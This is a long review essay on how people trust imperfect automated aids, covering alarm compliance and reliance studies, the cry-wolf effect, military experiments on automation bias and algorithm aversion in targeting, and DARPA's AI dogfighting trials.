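Joachim Meyer, an industrial engineer, proposed in 2001 that compliance with alarms and reliance on silence are separate processes. If they are fully separate, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses only reliance. Operators would also be sensible to behave this way. If a detector gives many false alarms but never misses anything, its operator can safely ignore the raw data until the alarm sounds.

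Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tested this by tracking the eyes of 39 student pilots. The pilots flew a simulated drone to its targets, searched the ground for small camouflaged objects, and watched a set of gauges for ten system failures. One group had no alerts and another had perfect ones. A third group's alerts gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while a fourth group's gave one false alarm and missed three failures.

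All four groups caught every failure when they had little else to do. When pilots were busy inspecting a target, they looked at the gauges about 4 seconds after an alert if their system was perfect or mostly missed failures, but 16 seconds after an alert if it mostly gave false alarms. They detected 42 per cent of failures with the system prone to false alarms, 58 per cent with the one prone to misses and 92 per cent with no alerts. The system prone to false alarms had signalled nine of the ten failures, so pilots overlooked or disregarded many correct alerts.

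Misses affected where pilots looked while the alert was silent. Pilots with the miss-prone system spent 19 per cent of their viewing time on the gauges, compared with 6 per cent for those with the perfect system. This fits Meyer's account. But pilots whose system mostly gave false alarms spent 11 per cent of their time on the gauges, even though their system's silence was almost as dependable as the perfect system's.

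An experiment by Dixon and Wickens, published in 2006, had suggested the same thing. Pilots flew ten simulated drone missions with ten system failures, and the imperfect alerts added either five false alarms or five misses. *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a University of Michigan dissertation (Schuler, 2024), describes the results as showing relatively independent effects. In a later report with a colleague, however, Dixon and Wickens thought that false alarms had affected both compliance and reliance, but that the experiment had not been sensitive enough to establish this.

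That report, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley's *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), published as a journal article the next year, describes a stronger test. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while monitoring a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, which went out of range in 40 of 80 trials. One group had an aid that caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms. Another had an aid that missed 32 of the 40 failures but gave no false alarms. Both aids were correct in 60 per cent of trials, and the researchers told students which kind of error to expect.

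The aid prone to false alarms was right 56 per cent of the time when it sounded and always right when it was silent. For the miss-prone aid, these rates were reversed. Meyer's account predicts that the two aids will have opposite effects on behaviour, and the effect of misses matched this prediction well. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to its alarms in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as students with a perfect aid (0.41 seconds), while students with the aid prone to false alarms took 1.69 seconds.

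False alarms affected how students behaved before an alarm as well as their compliance with it. In the seconds before any alarm, when students could have concentrated entirely on the joystick, those with the aid prone to false alarms had an average tracking error of 243, compared with no higher than 131 for students with a perfect aid or none. The false-alarm group was apparently watching the gauge, even though their aid had never missed a failure. They also detected failures less well than students with no aid, with a d′ of 2.04 compared with 3.03. The miss-prone group's d′ of 2.61 was not reliably different from that of students with no aid.

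One possible explanation is that false alarms are easier to notice. They interrupt and annoy people, who may then conclude that the whole system is poor, whereas a miss may go unnoticed until it is too late. This explanation is probably incomplete, because researchers have found the same asymmetry when feedback made both kinds of error equally visible. Another explanation is specific to the experiment. The aid sounded in 72 of 80 trials, so a student who glanced at the gauge early may just have been preparing for an alarm that was almost certain to come. Dixon and colleagues considered this, but pointed out that preparation should have made students respond faster, and they responded more slowly.

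The spillover can also occur in the other direction. For *Examining single- and multiple-process theories of trust in automation* (2009), Rice had people search aerial photographs for weapons with an aid that was between 55 and 100 per cent reliable. False alarms reduced compliance a lot and reliance a little, while misses reduced reliance a lot and compliance a little. Rice concluded that each kind of error mainly affects one of these behaviours but also has a weaker effect on trust in general.

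Other experiments have found that false alarms are the less harmful error. Schuler describes one by Wickens and Colcombe (2007), *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, in which student pilots watched for conflicts with other aircraft while doing a tracking task. They performed better when false alarms outnumbered misses by four to one than when the two were equal. In a simulated chemical plant, Gérard and Manzey found that people reacted more strongly to misses. Cutting the predictive value of alarms from 90 to 70 per cent reduced compliance by about a quarter, and cutting the predictive value of silence only from 98 to 93 per cent reduced reliance by as much.

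Schuler's own work gives more support to Meyer. His meta-analysis of dual-task experiments found that people followed alarms without checking more often when alarms had a higher predictive value, and accepted silence more often when silence did. In his laboratory study, people also adjusted to the two values separately. Dixon and colleagues tested only about eight students per group, and their aid's errors were all of one kind, which is an extreme case. On balance, compliance and reliance seem distinct, but many false alarms can make an operator doubt silence even when it is reliable. The size of this effect probably depends on how easy the errors are to see and how hard it is to check.

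### The 70 per cent threshold

An automated aid is usually said to be worth having only if it is at least about 70 per cent reliable, a figure that comes from a 2007 synthesis by Wickens and Dixon. According to Schuler, they took 35 results from 20 studies, compared people's performance with and without an aid, and fitted a line relating the aid's benefit to its reliability. The line crossed zero at about 70 per cent, so aids helped on average above that level and people did better alone below it.

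Reliability explained 41 per cent of the variation in these results. Some of the rest may have come from differences in how reliability was calculated. The drone simulator's alerts counted as 60 per cent reliable because they made four errors against ten failures, a calculation that ignores the time when they were correctly silent. The version prone to false alarms caught nine of the ten failures, and nine of its twelve alarms were right. The joystick experiment's aids were also described as 60 per cent reliable, but that figure included correct silences, so a threshold of 70 per cent would be hard to apply to both.

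The joystick experiment showed that one aid can do more harm than another even when their reliability, calculated the same way, is equal. An aid's benefit also depends on the operator's skill. The mine-detection software was well above the threshold at 83 per cent but gave no benefit, because practised students were just as good. A less accurate aid might help someone who would otherwise be guessing.

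People also don't always leave a task to whichever is better at it, themselves or the machine. In Wiczorek and Meyer's *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019), 80 students sorted good products from faulty ones by the length of bars on a screen. The researchers made the task hard enough that an average student would have a d′ of about 1.7. Half the students had an aid with a d′ of 2.6 (right 90 per cent of the time), and half had one with a d′ of 1.05 (right 70 per cent of the time). Students with the better aid used it too little, and trusted it about as much as they trusted themselves. Those with the worse aid used it when they should have ignored it. Telling students after each decision whether they had been right improved their use of the better aid but did not stop them using the worse one.

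Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that the students treated the aid as a teammate and felt they should combine its output with their own judgement. That would explain why both groups ended up in the middle. It also means designers can't count on operators to disregard a bad aid, which supports setting some minimum standard, even if 70 per cent is not the right one for every task.

Schuler's later meta-analysis doesn't show whether the 70 per cent threshold is right, because it measured how often people followed or checked an aid, whereas the threshold concerns whether they would have performed better without it. But its results suggest that designers should set separate limits for the predictive value of alarms and of silence, since people respond to both.

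In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 36 students classify shapes as circles or ellipses, either alone or with advice that was 82 or 50 per cent accurate. Students answered more slowly with the 50 per cent aid, which was no better than chance, than with no aid. The better aid did not make them significantly faster than working alone, though it did help with the difficult shapes. When the researchers mixed aids of different reliability at random, performance depended less on each aid's reliability and more on whether each piece of advice was right. An operator who receives reports from several sensors in quick succession could have the same trouble applying a separate level of trust to each.

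### The cry-wolf effect

When most alarms are false, people respond to them more slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Wiczorek and Meyer trace it to a common policy in dangerous industries, where designers set alarm thresholds very low to miss as few emergencies as possible. Under that policy, an operator in the sea described above, where mines are rare, gets 24 or more false alarms for each mine.

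The name suggests that operators become careless, but ignoring an alarm can be a reasonable decision. Let v be the probability that an alarm is right, C the cost of responding to a false one and M the cost of ignoring a true one. Responding is worthwhile if

v > C / (C + M)

If ignoring a mine and checking a rock are equally bad, the operator should ignore alarms that are right less than half the time. If ignoring a mine is a thousand times as bad, the operator should check any alarm with more than about a 0.1 per cent chance of being right, and the 4 per cent alarms are well above that threshold. An operator can therefore have little trust in an alarm and still be right to act on it every time.

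Schuler reviews several findings that suggest people respond roughly this way. In an early study by Bliss, a few participants ignored all alarms that were right 25 per cent of the time and obeyed all those that were right 75 per cent of the time. Manzey and colleagues later ran four experiments in a simulated chemical plant, varying the share of correct alarms from 10 to 90 per cent. When people could not check an alarm, most either obeyed nearly all alarms or ignored nearly all of them, and they ignored nearly all only when alarms were right half the time or less.

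People ignored far fewer alarms when Manzey and colleagues let them look at the underlying data, even when checking took more effort. When their other task became more demanding, they started ignoring alarms again. The cry-wolf effect therefore seems to depend a good deal on whether operators have the means and time to check. Schuler likewise found that people gave up some detection accuracy to spend more attention on a second task, which can be sensible.

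Operators can still make poor decisions even when they know how often the alarms are right. A common habit is probability matching, in which someone who knows that alarms are right 70 per cent of the time obeys about 70 per cent of them. If they choose which ones at random, they will be right 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 70 per cent if they obeyed every alarm.

### Early and obvious errors

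The timing of errors can matter as well as their number. Schuler describes experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues in which people identified underwater vessels with an aid whose reliability switched between 55 and 95 per cent. People increased their use of the aid slowly when it began badly and improved, but cut back by more when it began well and got worse. In a simulated X-ray task that Zhang and colleagues cite, people who expected high reliability were also more sensitive to changes in it.

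One proposed reason is that people expect machines to be perfect. When a machine makes an error, they conclude that they were wrong about it altogether and underestimate it. Zhang and colleagues report that this can make people reluctant to use an aid that would have improved their decisions.

Errors on easy cases are especially damaging to trust. If software flags an obvious rock as a mine, an operator may wonder what else it gets wrong. That is a reasonable inference about a colleague, since someone who can't recognise an obvious rock is unlikely to be good at finding faint mines. It is less safe for software, which may fail on images that people find easy and succeed on ones they find impossible. An operator who stops trusting the software after an obvious mistake could lose its help on the images where it is better than they are. But the mistake might also mean that the software works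 badly on this type of seabed, and the operator can't tell from one image which is the case.

This could help explain why experiments disagree about false alarms. In the sonar task, students without feedback could easily mistake a false alarm for a real mine. In the joystick task, a green or red flash after every trial showed students whether they had answered correctly, so they could soon work out when the aid had been wrong.

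### Telling operators how often a system errs

Since people learn slowly from experience and react too strongly to individual errors, it might help to tell them the error rates. Knocton and colleagues found that doing so increased trust and stopped students from copying the software's change of threshold. Hearing about errors may have increased trust because the script also explained that the commander had chosen the setting and that it would affect how many mines the software found. This gave students a reason for the false alarms besides incompetence.

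Error rates are easy to state misleadingly. The script said that the software would give false alarms on 24 or 12 per cent of trials, but those were the rates for mine-free images, which made up half the total. The true figures were 12 and 6 per cent of trials. In waters with few mines, an operator could instead underestimate the problem, because a false-alarm rate of 24 per cent sounds tolerable even though 96 per cent of the alarms would be false.

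The kind of figure people are given about an aid may therefore matter. Schuler reviews an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which people used an imperfect aid to tell friendly soldiers from enemies. Participants who knew the predictive value of the aid's "unknown" signal relied on it more appropriately than those who didn't. Bagheri and Jamieson, by contrast, told people an aid's hit rate in a flight simulation and found no improvement in performance. To use a hit rate, people also need the false-alarm rate and the base rate, and have to combine all three.

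Counts are easier to combine than percentages. In a study of 48 physicians, also in Schuler's review, 10 per cent of answers were correct when the physicians had to work out a predictive value from probabilities, compared with 46 per cent when they had counts of patients. In a briefing, mine hunters could likewise be told that the software will mark about 2,470 of the next 10,000 images and that about 90 of those will contain a mine. But to give these counts, someone has to know how many mines are there, which is partly what the navy is searching to find out.

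Telling people how reliable an aid was also had little effect on their behaviour. Barg-Walkow and Rogers told people that an aid was 60, 75 or 90 per cent reliable when it was always 75 per cent reliable. Zhang and colleagues report that those told 60 or 75 per cent underestimated its reliability, while those told 90 per cent judged it more accurately. According to Schuler, however, what people were told did not change how much they complied with the aid or relied on it. In his own experiments, people who received information about an aid's likely accuracy adapted only slightly faster than those who did not. People seem to give more weight to the errors they see than to the reliability figure they are given.

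### From students to trained drone operators

The US Army tried to reproduce the basic effect of reliability with its own drone operators. For *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2022), Wilson, Long and colleagues recruited 22 soldiers qualified to operate Gray Eagle or Shadow drones, with an average of about six years' experience. Each spent an hour in the Army's simulator looking for an important person in a crowded area. They also tested a system that reported the positions of enemy armoured vehicles, confirming or rejecting each report. The system was 90 per cent accurate for half of the soldiers and 70 per cent for the other half.

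Two established trust questionnaires, including the one by Jian and colleagues, showed no difference between the groups, but some individual questions did. Operators with the more accurate system were more likely to say that it analysed problems consistently and that they would believe it over themselves when unsure. These answers are suggestive, but with many questions, some will tend to show a difference by chance. The researchers had planned for 34 participants and a large effect, but they had only 22 participants and the effect was very small.

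The operators took part in the evening, after a duty day of more than twelve hours. The most tired operators showed the largest difference in trust between the two systems, and the least tired showed hardly any. The 22 operators were divided among three levels of fatigue and two systems, so this result rests on very few people in each group. But it agrees with Wohleber and Matthews (2018), *Vigilance and Automation Dependence in Operation of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS)*. According to Wilson and colleagues, people in that study who controlled several simulated drones depended less on an unreliable aid as the session went on and they grew tired. This may be because monitoring a poor aid takes effort, so tired people stop using it.

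The operators in the Army study had to check every report anyway and lost only a little time on a false one, so the study doesn't show that trained operators are indifferent to accuracy. The F-16 pilots in Cafarelli and Hansman's simulator faced missiles, and their trust fell clearly as false alarms increased. Slower responses after many false alarms have appeared in students, student pilots and F-16 pilots, so this effect probably carries over to the field, although its size may differ.

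Results that depend on spotting errors are less likely to carry over from students to experienced sonar operators. Knocton and colleagues expect experienced operators to recognise the software's mistakes sooner. These operators could then trust the software less, because they would notice more of its errors, or they could learn which kinds of seabed cause those errors.

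## Experiments with officers and cadets: what makes commanders accept a machine's advice

Commanders who have to approve a strike often can't look at the image for themselves, as sonar operators and drone crews usually can. They must accept or reject a recommendation from a staff officer or from software known as a decision-support system. American commanders used such systems to speed up targeting in the 2026 war against Iran.

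Commanders can make two opposite mistakes with such a system. Automation bias is following its output when it is wrong and the person could have known better. Algorithm aversion is rejecting its output when it is right, or better than the alternative. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) criticizes legal and ethical scholars for often assuming, without evidence, that commanders will rubber-stamp a machine's targets. Aversion can also lead to deaths, and Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress.

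### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public. The public sample came from Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. To match the cadets, the researchers kept only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

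Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer and could not see every feature clearly. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could keep their answer or switch. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

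To look for automation bias, the researchers used the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. These figures understate how often people followed bad advice, because they appear to be based on all the easier trials with AI advice, and the advice was correct in about half of those. In a separate analysis of only the trials with wrong advice, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, so cadets still followed wrong advice less than half as often.

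It is less clear that the public were biased. They got 52 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 77 per cent for cadets and the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has no good reason to prefer their own first answer to an adviser's, so some of the public's switching may have been sensible. The gap between the groups remained after adjusting for practice scores, so skill probably doesn't explain all of it, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill.

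Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training explains the difference, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets scored nearly twice as high as the public on AI knowledge. They were both more excited about the technology and more worried about its dangers. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public agreed. Yet neither background in AI nor attitudes to it predicted who would follow wrong advice once the analysis controlled for whether a person was a cadet or a member of the public. The cause could just as well be general military training, the kind of person West Point admits, or closer attention from cadets who were earning a small amount of course credit.

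The researchers also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, and members of the public did so in 45.1 per cent. They conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, and that whatever protected cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice.

These figures must include many people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to switch. They use the same totals as before, so if the AI was right about half the time, the cadets "rejected" its advice in nearly nine out of ten of the trials in which it was right. They could only have done that if their first answers were wrong in nearly nine out of ten of those trials, yet they had just scored 77 per cent on the task in practice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence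 in a first answer. The experiment is decent evidence that cadets resist bad advice better than young civilians do, but very weak evidence of how often either group turns down good advice.

### How cadets responded to a claim of testing

Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the young civilians, who switched in 11.7 and 11.4 per cent of trials. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to either group. (The paper's summary statistics give overall switching rates about twice as high as these, so the comparison between conditions is more reliable than the exact percentages.)

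Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the cadets' trust was calibrated, since they paid attention to evidence of competence and not to whether the adviser was a machine. But the experimenters had randomised whether the advice was right, regardless of the description, so an "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as one still in testing. Calibrated cadets would therefore have trusted both equally. The civilians, who ignored the description, came closer to doing so, though probably by accident.

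The cadets could not have known this, because they got no feedback after the practice rounds. They were reasonable to give the claim some weight, since outside an experiment a well-tested system usually is better than an untested one. But the size of the effect is worrying, because one sentence about testing nearly doubled how often they changed their minds. That sentence did not include the adviser's test results, so a supplier could truthfully write it about a system that had done badly in its tests.

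The comparison has other limits. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and AI became far more familiar in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology. That is true, but willingness to take an AI's advice might depend on it. The design also covers only errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice. It could not detect errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system gave no alert, as with the missed gauge failures in the drone simulator. Horowitz also told Defense One (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

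### Knowing a little about AI

The effect of knowledge on the use of advice is clearer in the full sample of 9,000. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person on knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. The chance of switching their answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the lowest scores, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

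The differences are small, and few people were near the top of the scale, with only 25 of the 9,000 answering both quiz questions about AI fully correctly. Switching was also not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was as likely to be right as wrong. Better evidence that knowledge helps comes from people who had done badly during practice. When the AI offered them a correction, their accuracy rose with their background in AI, from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent.

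People also weighed the adviser's competence against their own. Those who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right. A claim that the AI had been extensively tested increased switching by just under 2 percentage points overall, mainly among people who already had a fairly high opinion of AI. It made little difference to people who distrusted AI. If officers are similar, publishing better test results will do little to persuade the sceptical ones.

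### Approving strikes in an Israeli experiment

In *Black Box Warfare*, Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky (2026) studied a decision with higher stakes than identifying an aircraft in a picture. They rebuilt the interface and functions of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting, and tested how it affected decisions about strikes. The abstract, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *AI for Military Support*, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants assessed intelligence about a target that came from either an AI or human analysts, according to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*.

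Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a machine, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. When they gave participants more detailed information, this difference disappeared.

The researchers call the gap algorithm aversion, but it could also be ordinary caution. The threshold for acting on an alarm, C / (C + M), also applies to strikes, where C is the harm of hitting a wrong target and M is the harm of letting a real one go. Suppose an officer thinks human analysts are right 95 per cent of the time and the software 85 per cent. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the officer needs only 50 per cent certainty and should approve both recommendations. If a wrong strike would kill many civilians and is nine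 times as bad as a missed target, the officer needs 90 per cent certainty and should approve only the analysts' recommendation. A modest difference in perceived competence can therefore produce a gap that appears mainly when collateral damage is high. Comparing approval rates can't show whether this gap is aversion, because that depends on whether the software really is less accurate than the analysts.

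"No automation bias" here means only that the participants did not defer to a machine more than to a colleague. They may still have deferred to both too readily.

The effect of added detail fits Lee and See's distinction between performance and process. Someone who can see what a recommendation is based on doesn't have to rely on the reputation of its source. According to the abstract, such "explainable AI" features also led to more thoughtful evaluation. But an explanation that makes officers more willing to accept a machine's targets is an improvement only if it also helps them notice the bad ones. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too hard to follow made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. Shereshevsky stresses that his is a single study with clear limitations.

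### Which features senior officers say they want

Senior officers influence which systems a military adopts and how it uses them. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies all the listed features in a description so that the researcher can estimate the average effect of each one separately. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology in a large war against an equally strong enemy, and rated their trust in it on a five-point scale. Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers (Lushenko, 2024, *Trust but verify*). When he showed them the same description twice, their ratings agreed 87 per cent of the time.

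The table gives the average effect of changing one feature, as a percentage of the full range of the scale. Ten per cent is 0.4 points on the five-point scale.

| Change in the description | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Civilian casualties: fewest to most | −31 |
| Precision: moderate to maximum | +11 |
| Regulation: none to international | +9 |
| Autonomy: some human control to full autonomy | −9 |
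| Purpose: strikes to intelligence collection | +7 |
| Contribution to the mission: medium to high | +5 |

Precision mattered about as much as human control or regulation. Officers were especially wary of fully autonomous strike systems. One wrote that they wanted accuracy above 95 per cent from strike systems with no human to hold accountable. As with the mine detector, that figure means little unless officers also know how common real targets are.

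The size of each effect depends on the range the researcher chose, so the table doesn't show that officers care three times as much about civilians as about precision. Civilian casualties ranged from almost none to a very large number, while even the least precise system had "moderate" precision. Describing a system as usually wrong might have affected trust much more.

The ratings also probably don't measure trust alone. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. A system can perform as expected and still kill many civilians, or operate without international regulation. Officers who marked such systems down were probably expressing disapproval of their use. One wrote of distrusting the "fielding" of a system that would kill one or two thousand civilians to save at most two soldiers, which is an objection to the policy rather than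 to the machine's reliability.

It made no measurable difference which other countries had the technology. One officer pointed out that if China had adopted it, China might also have developed countermeasures. That is a good reason to expect the technology to perform worse against China, but too few officers reasoned this way to affect the average.

In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at American universities. They trusted the technology more than the senior officers did, and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly ones that contributed a lot to the mission. This is slightly at odds with the West Point result, in which cadets were the cautious group, but the West Point researchers compared cadets with civilians, whereas Lushenko compared them with officers who had decades of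 service. Accepting a known error rate for the sake of mission success is also different from failing to notice an error.

### Deciding whether to shoot

An Australian team observed how trainee officers responded to a machine's advice and also asked them about it. For *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues had trainees at the Australian Defence Force Academy play a gunner protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. In each of 12 short video clips, a stranger appeared, and the trainee could either hold fire or click a mouse to shoot. The stranger might produce a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera or a phone. Some clips had text labels like those recognition software adds to images, and some labels were wrong.

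The labels had no significant effect on the decisions of the first 54 trainees. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need labels, so they darkened and blurred it for another 27 trainees. Correct decisions fell from 78 to 69 per cent, but the labels still had no significant effect.

The trainees could have benefited from help with some decisions. One series of clips featured an oddly shaped camera. In the clear footage, when the label was wrong and the stranger wore military clothing, a trainee had an estimated 94 per cent chance of deciding correctly if the stranger held a rifle, but only 32 per cent if the stranger held the camera. Most trainees would therefore have shot the person holding the camera. Trainees were overwhelmingly confident in their decisions, including the wrong ones.

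Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that both the fears and the hopes about such labels may be premature, at least in simple situations where people feel able to trust their own eyes. But the experiment had so few trainees that it could easily have missed a useful effect. In the clear clips with a gun or a phone, the estimated rate of correct decisions was 92 per cent with a wrong label and 96 per cent with a right one. If that difference is real, correct labels more than halved the errors, but it could also be due to chance.

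Many trainees said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake, much as people in other experiments lost faith in aids that made obvious errors. They also had about 20 seconds per clip, and some found the pace slow. With less time, they might have depended on the labels more. When the footage was blurred, trainees said in 45 per cent of answers about wrong labels that the label had made their decision worse, although the decisions themselves showed no clear sign of this. People may not accurately report what influenced them.

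### Why the results differ

The experiments seem to conflict on whether military people trust machines too much or too little, partly because they compare different things. The West Point study compared advice with the truth, so it could count mistakes. The Israeli study compared a machine with a human source, and Lushenko compared different descriptions of machines, so neither could show whether anyone trusted a machine more or less than it deserved.

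The tasks also differed in what people could check. Cadets could see the aircraft and trainees could see the stranger, and both groups relied mostly on what they saw. The Israeli participants had to judge intelligence that someone or something else had produced, so the source mattered more until they had enough detail to judge the target for themselves. This explanation is incomplete, because many of the young civilians in the aircraft task were practically guessing and still treated the AI and the human analyst much alike.

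The stakes may explain some of the remaining difference. Shereshevsky cites earlier research in which people became reluctant to rely on machines for high-risk decisions, and in his own study the gap was widest when the most civilians were in danger. The participants' experience could matter too. The University of Haifa team planned its study after press reports about AI targeting in Gaza, so Israeli personnel may already have had firm opinions about such systems. Nobody has yet given the same task to cadets, serving soldiers and senior officers, which would show how much of the difference comes from the people and how much from the task.

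### From an experiment to a war

Because the researchers assigned features at random, these experiments can show that a description, a source or an added detail changes people's answers. They are much weaker evidence of how often commanders would make each mistake in a war, when they are tired and under orders and people will die. Patton and Wickens found that even outside war, how much people say they trust automation is only loosely related to how much they depend on it.

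Wrong advice was also unusually common in the West Point and Australian experiments. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer whose software has been right for months has less reason to check it than a cadet whose adviser is wrong half the time. These experiments may therefore underestimate automation bias towards the most reliable systems.

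The behaviour reported from Gaza looks quite unlike the aversion in the Israeli experiment. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians*, +972 Magazine found that Israeli personnel ignored a 10 per cent false-positive rate in a system that listed suspected militants. Kahn and colleagues think that early accounts of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. Jon Lindsay, in an article for Georgia Tech (2026), likewise argues that lax rules of engagement probably mattered more than automation bias.

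If they are right, the experiments and the reports are compatible. A soldier may be sceptical of a machine and still approve its targets because the rules allow its error rate. Experiments that measure individuals' own judgement leave out the orders that would limit it in war.

Commanders also can't be averse to a machine's advice unless they know a machine is involved. The experimenters always identified the source of the advice, but the NZ Herald reports that intelligence reports to senior Israeli leaders did not indicate how the intelligence had been obtained. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a related problem, in which software determines which options reach a commander. Participants in these experiments judged the cases researchers gave them. Even a commander who carefully examines each recommendation can't reject the software's omissions.

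Commanders who are cautious about each recommendation may still approve more strikes overall. Shereshevsky imagines human analysts who find 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 targets a day, or about 18,000 a year. Commanders who rejected nine out of ten of the system's targets would still approve some 1,800 strikes, compared with 100 if they accepted everything the analysts found.

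## AI fighter pilots and drone wingmen: judging a system that learns

Commanders who review targets usually have some time to question each one, but pilots in a dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft, have only seconds. They must decide beforehand how far to trust software that flies for them or beside them. Since 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's riskier research, has used dogfighting to study this trust. Its work began with a simulated tournament, moved on to an F-16 flown by AI, and helped persuade the US Air Force to buy drones that will fight alongside its crewed jets. Unlike Auto GCAS, which has one basic response to one danger, the dogfighting software learns its tactics by trial and error, and engineers keep retraining it.

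### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA first wanted to know whether an AI could learn to dogfight. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the competition that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory ran to find out. Eight teams built agents, programs that each flew one simulated fighter against another. The laboratory gave the teams practice opponents of increasing skill. The simplest flew straight and level, a better one chose scripted responses based on the state of the fight, and the best had learned to fight on its own.

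The self-taught opponent used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries an action and the simulator returns the new state of the fight and a reward, which may be negative. Over many fights the program develops a policy, which gives an action for each situation. This program practised against earlier versions of itself. Whenever it won a set share of those fights, the laboratory saved a copy, added it to the pool of opponents and began training the next version. The simulation ran much faster than real time, so the program could fight far more often than any human pilot.

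In the August 2020 final, an agent from Heron Systems, a company outside the Pentagon's usual suppliers, beat Lockheed Martin's agent by 16 kills to 4. Heron's agent then fought an F-16 Weapons Instructor Course graduate with the call sign Banger, who wore a virtual-reality headset that gave him roughly the same information as the agent. The agent won all five fights, which started from neutral positions at different altitudes, mostly with very accurate gunfire as the two aircraft first met. In the last fight, Banger survived the early passes by manoeuvring aggressively out of the agent's plane of motion before losing.

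DeMay and colleagues conclude that AI agents can surpass human experts. That is fair for this game, but they also acknowledge that the game had unrealistic features, such as "perfect state information", which meant the agent always knew exactly where its opponent was and how it was moving. In a real fight it would have to work this out from sensors, and an agent that wins by shooting precisely could lose much of its advantage if its information were slightly wrong or late. The fifth fight also suggests that the size of the agent's advantage depended on what its opponent tried, and Banger had only five fights to look for a weakness.

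### From the simulator to a real F-16

The tournament prepared for a larger programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE). Defense One's *US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen* (2019) described ACE as a test of how well pilots and AI trust each other in a dogfight. DARPA's stated aim was to increase trust in combat autonomy. This differs slightly from calibrating trust, because a rise in trust can then count as a success whether or not the AI deserves it.

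ACE put its agents into the X-62A, a modified F-16 that carried safety pilots who could disconnect the AI. The X-62A made 21 test flights for the project between December 2022 and September 2023 (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests*, 2024). The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights (Kohler, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, 2024).

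In September 2023 the X-62A fought a crewed F-16. The team progressed from defensive to offensive manoeuvres, then to nose-to-nose passes in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. At that speed, an aircraft covers the distance in just over a second. The safety pilots never had to disconnect the AI during the dogfights. The agents had to follow rules on avoiding the ground and other aircraft, on where they could use weapons and on keeping a clear line of fire.

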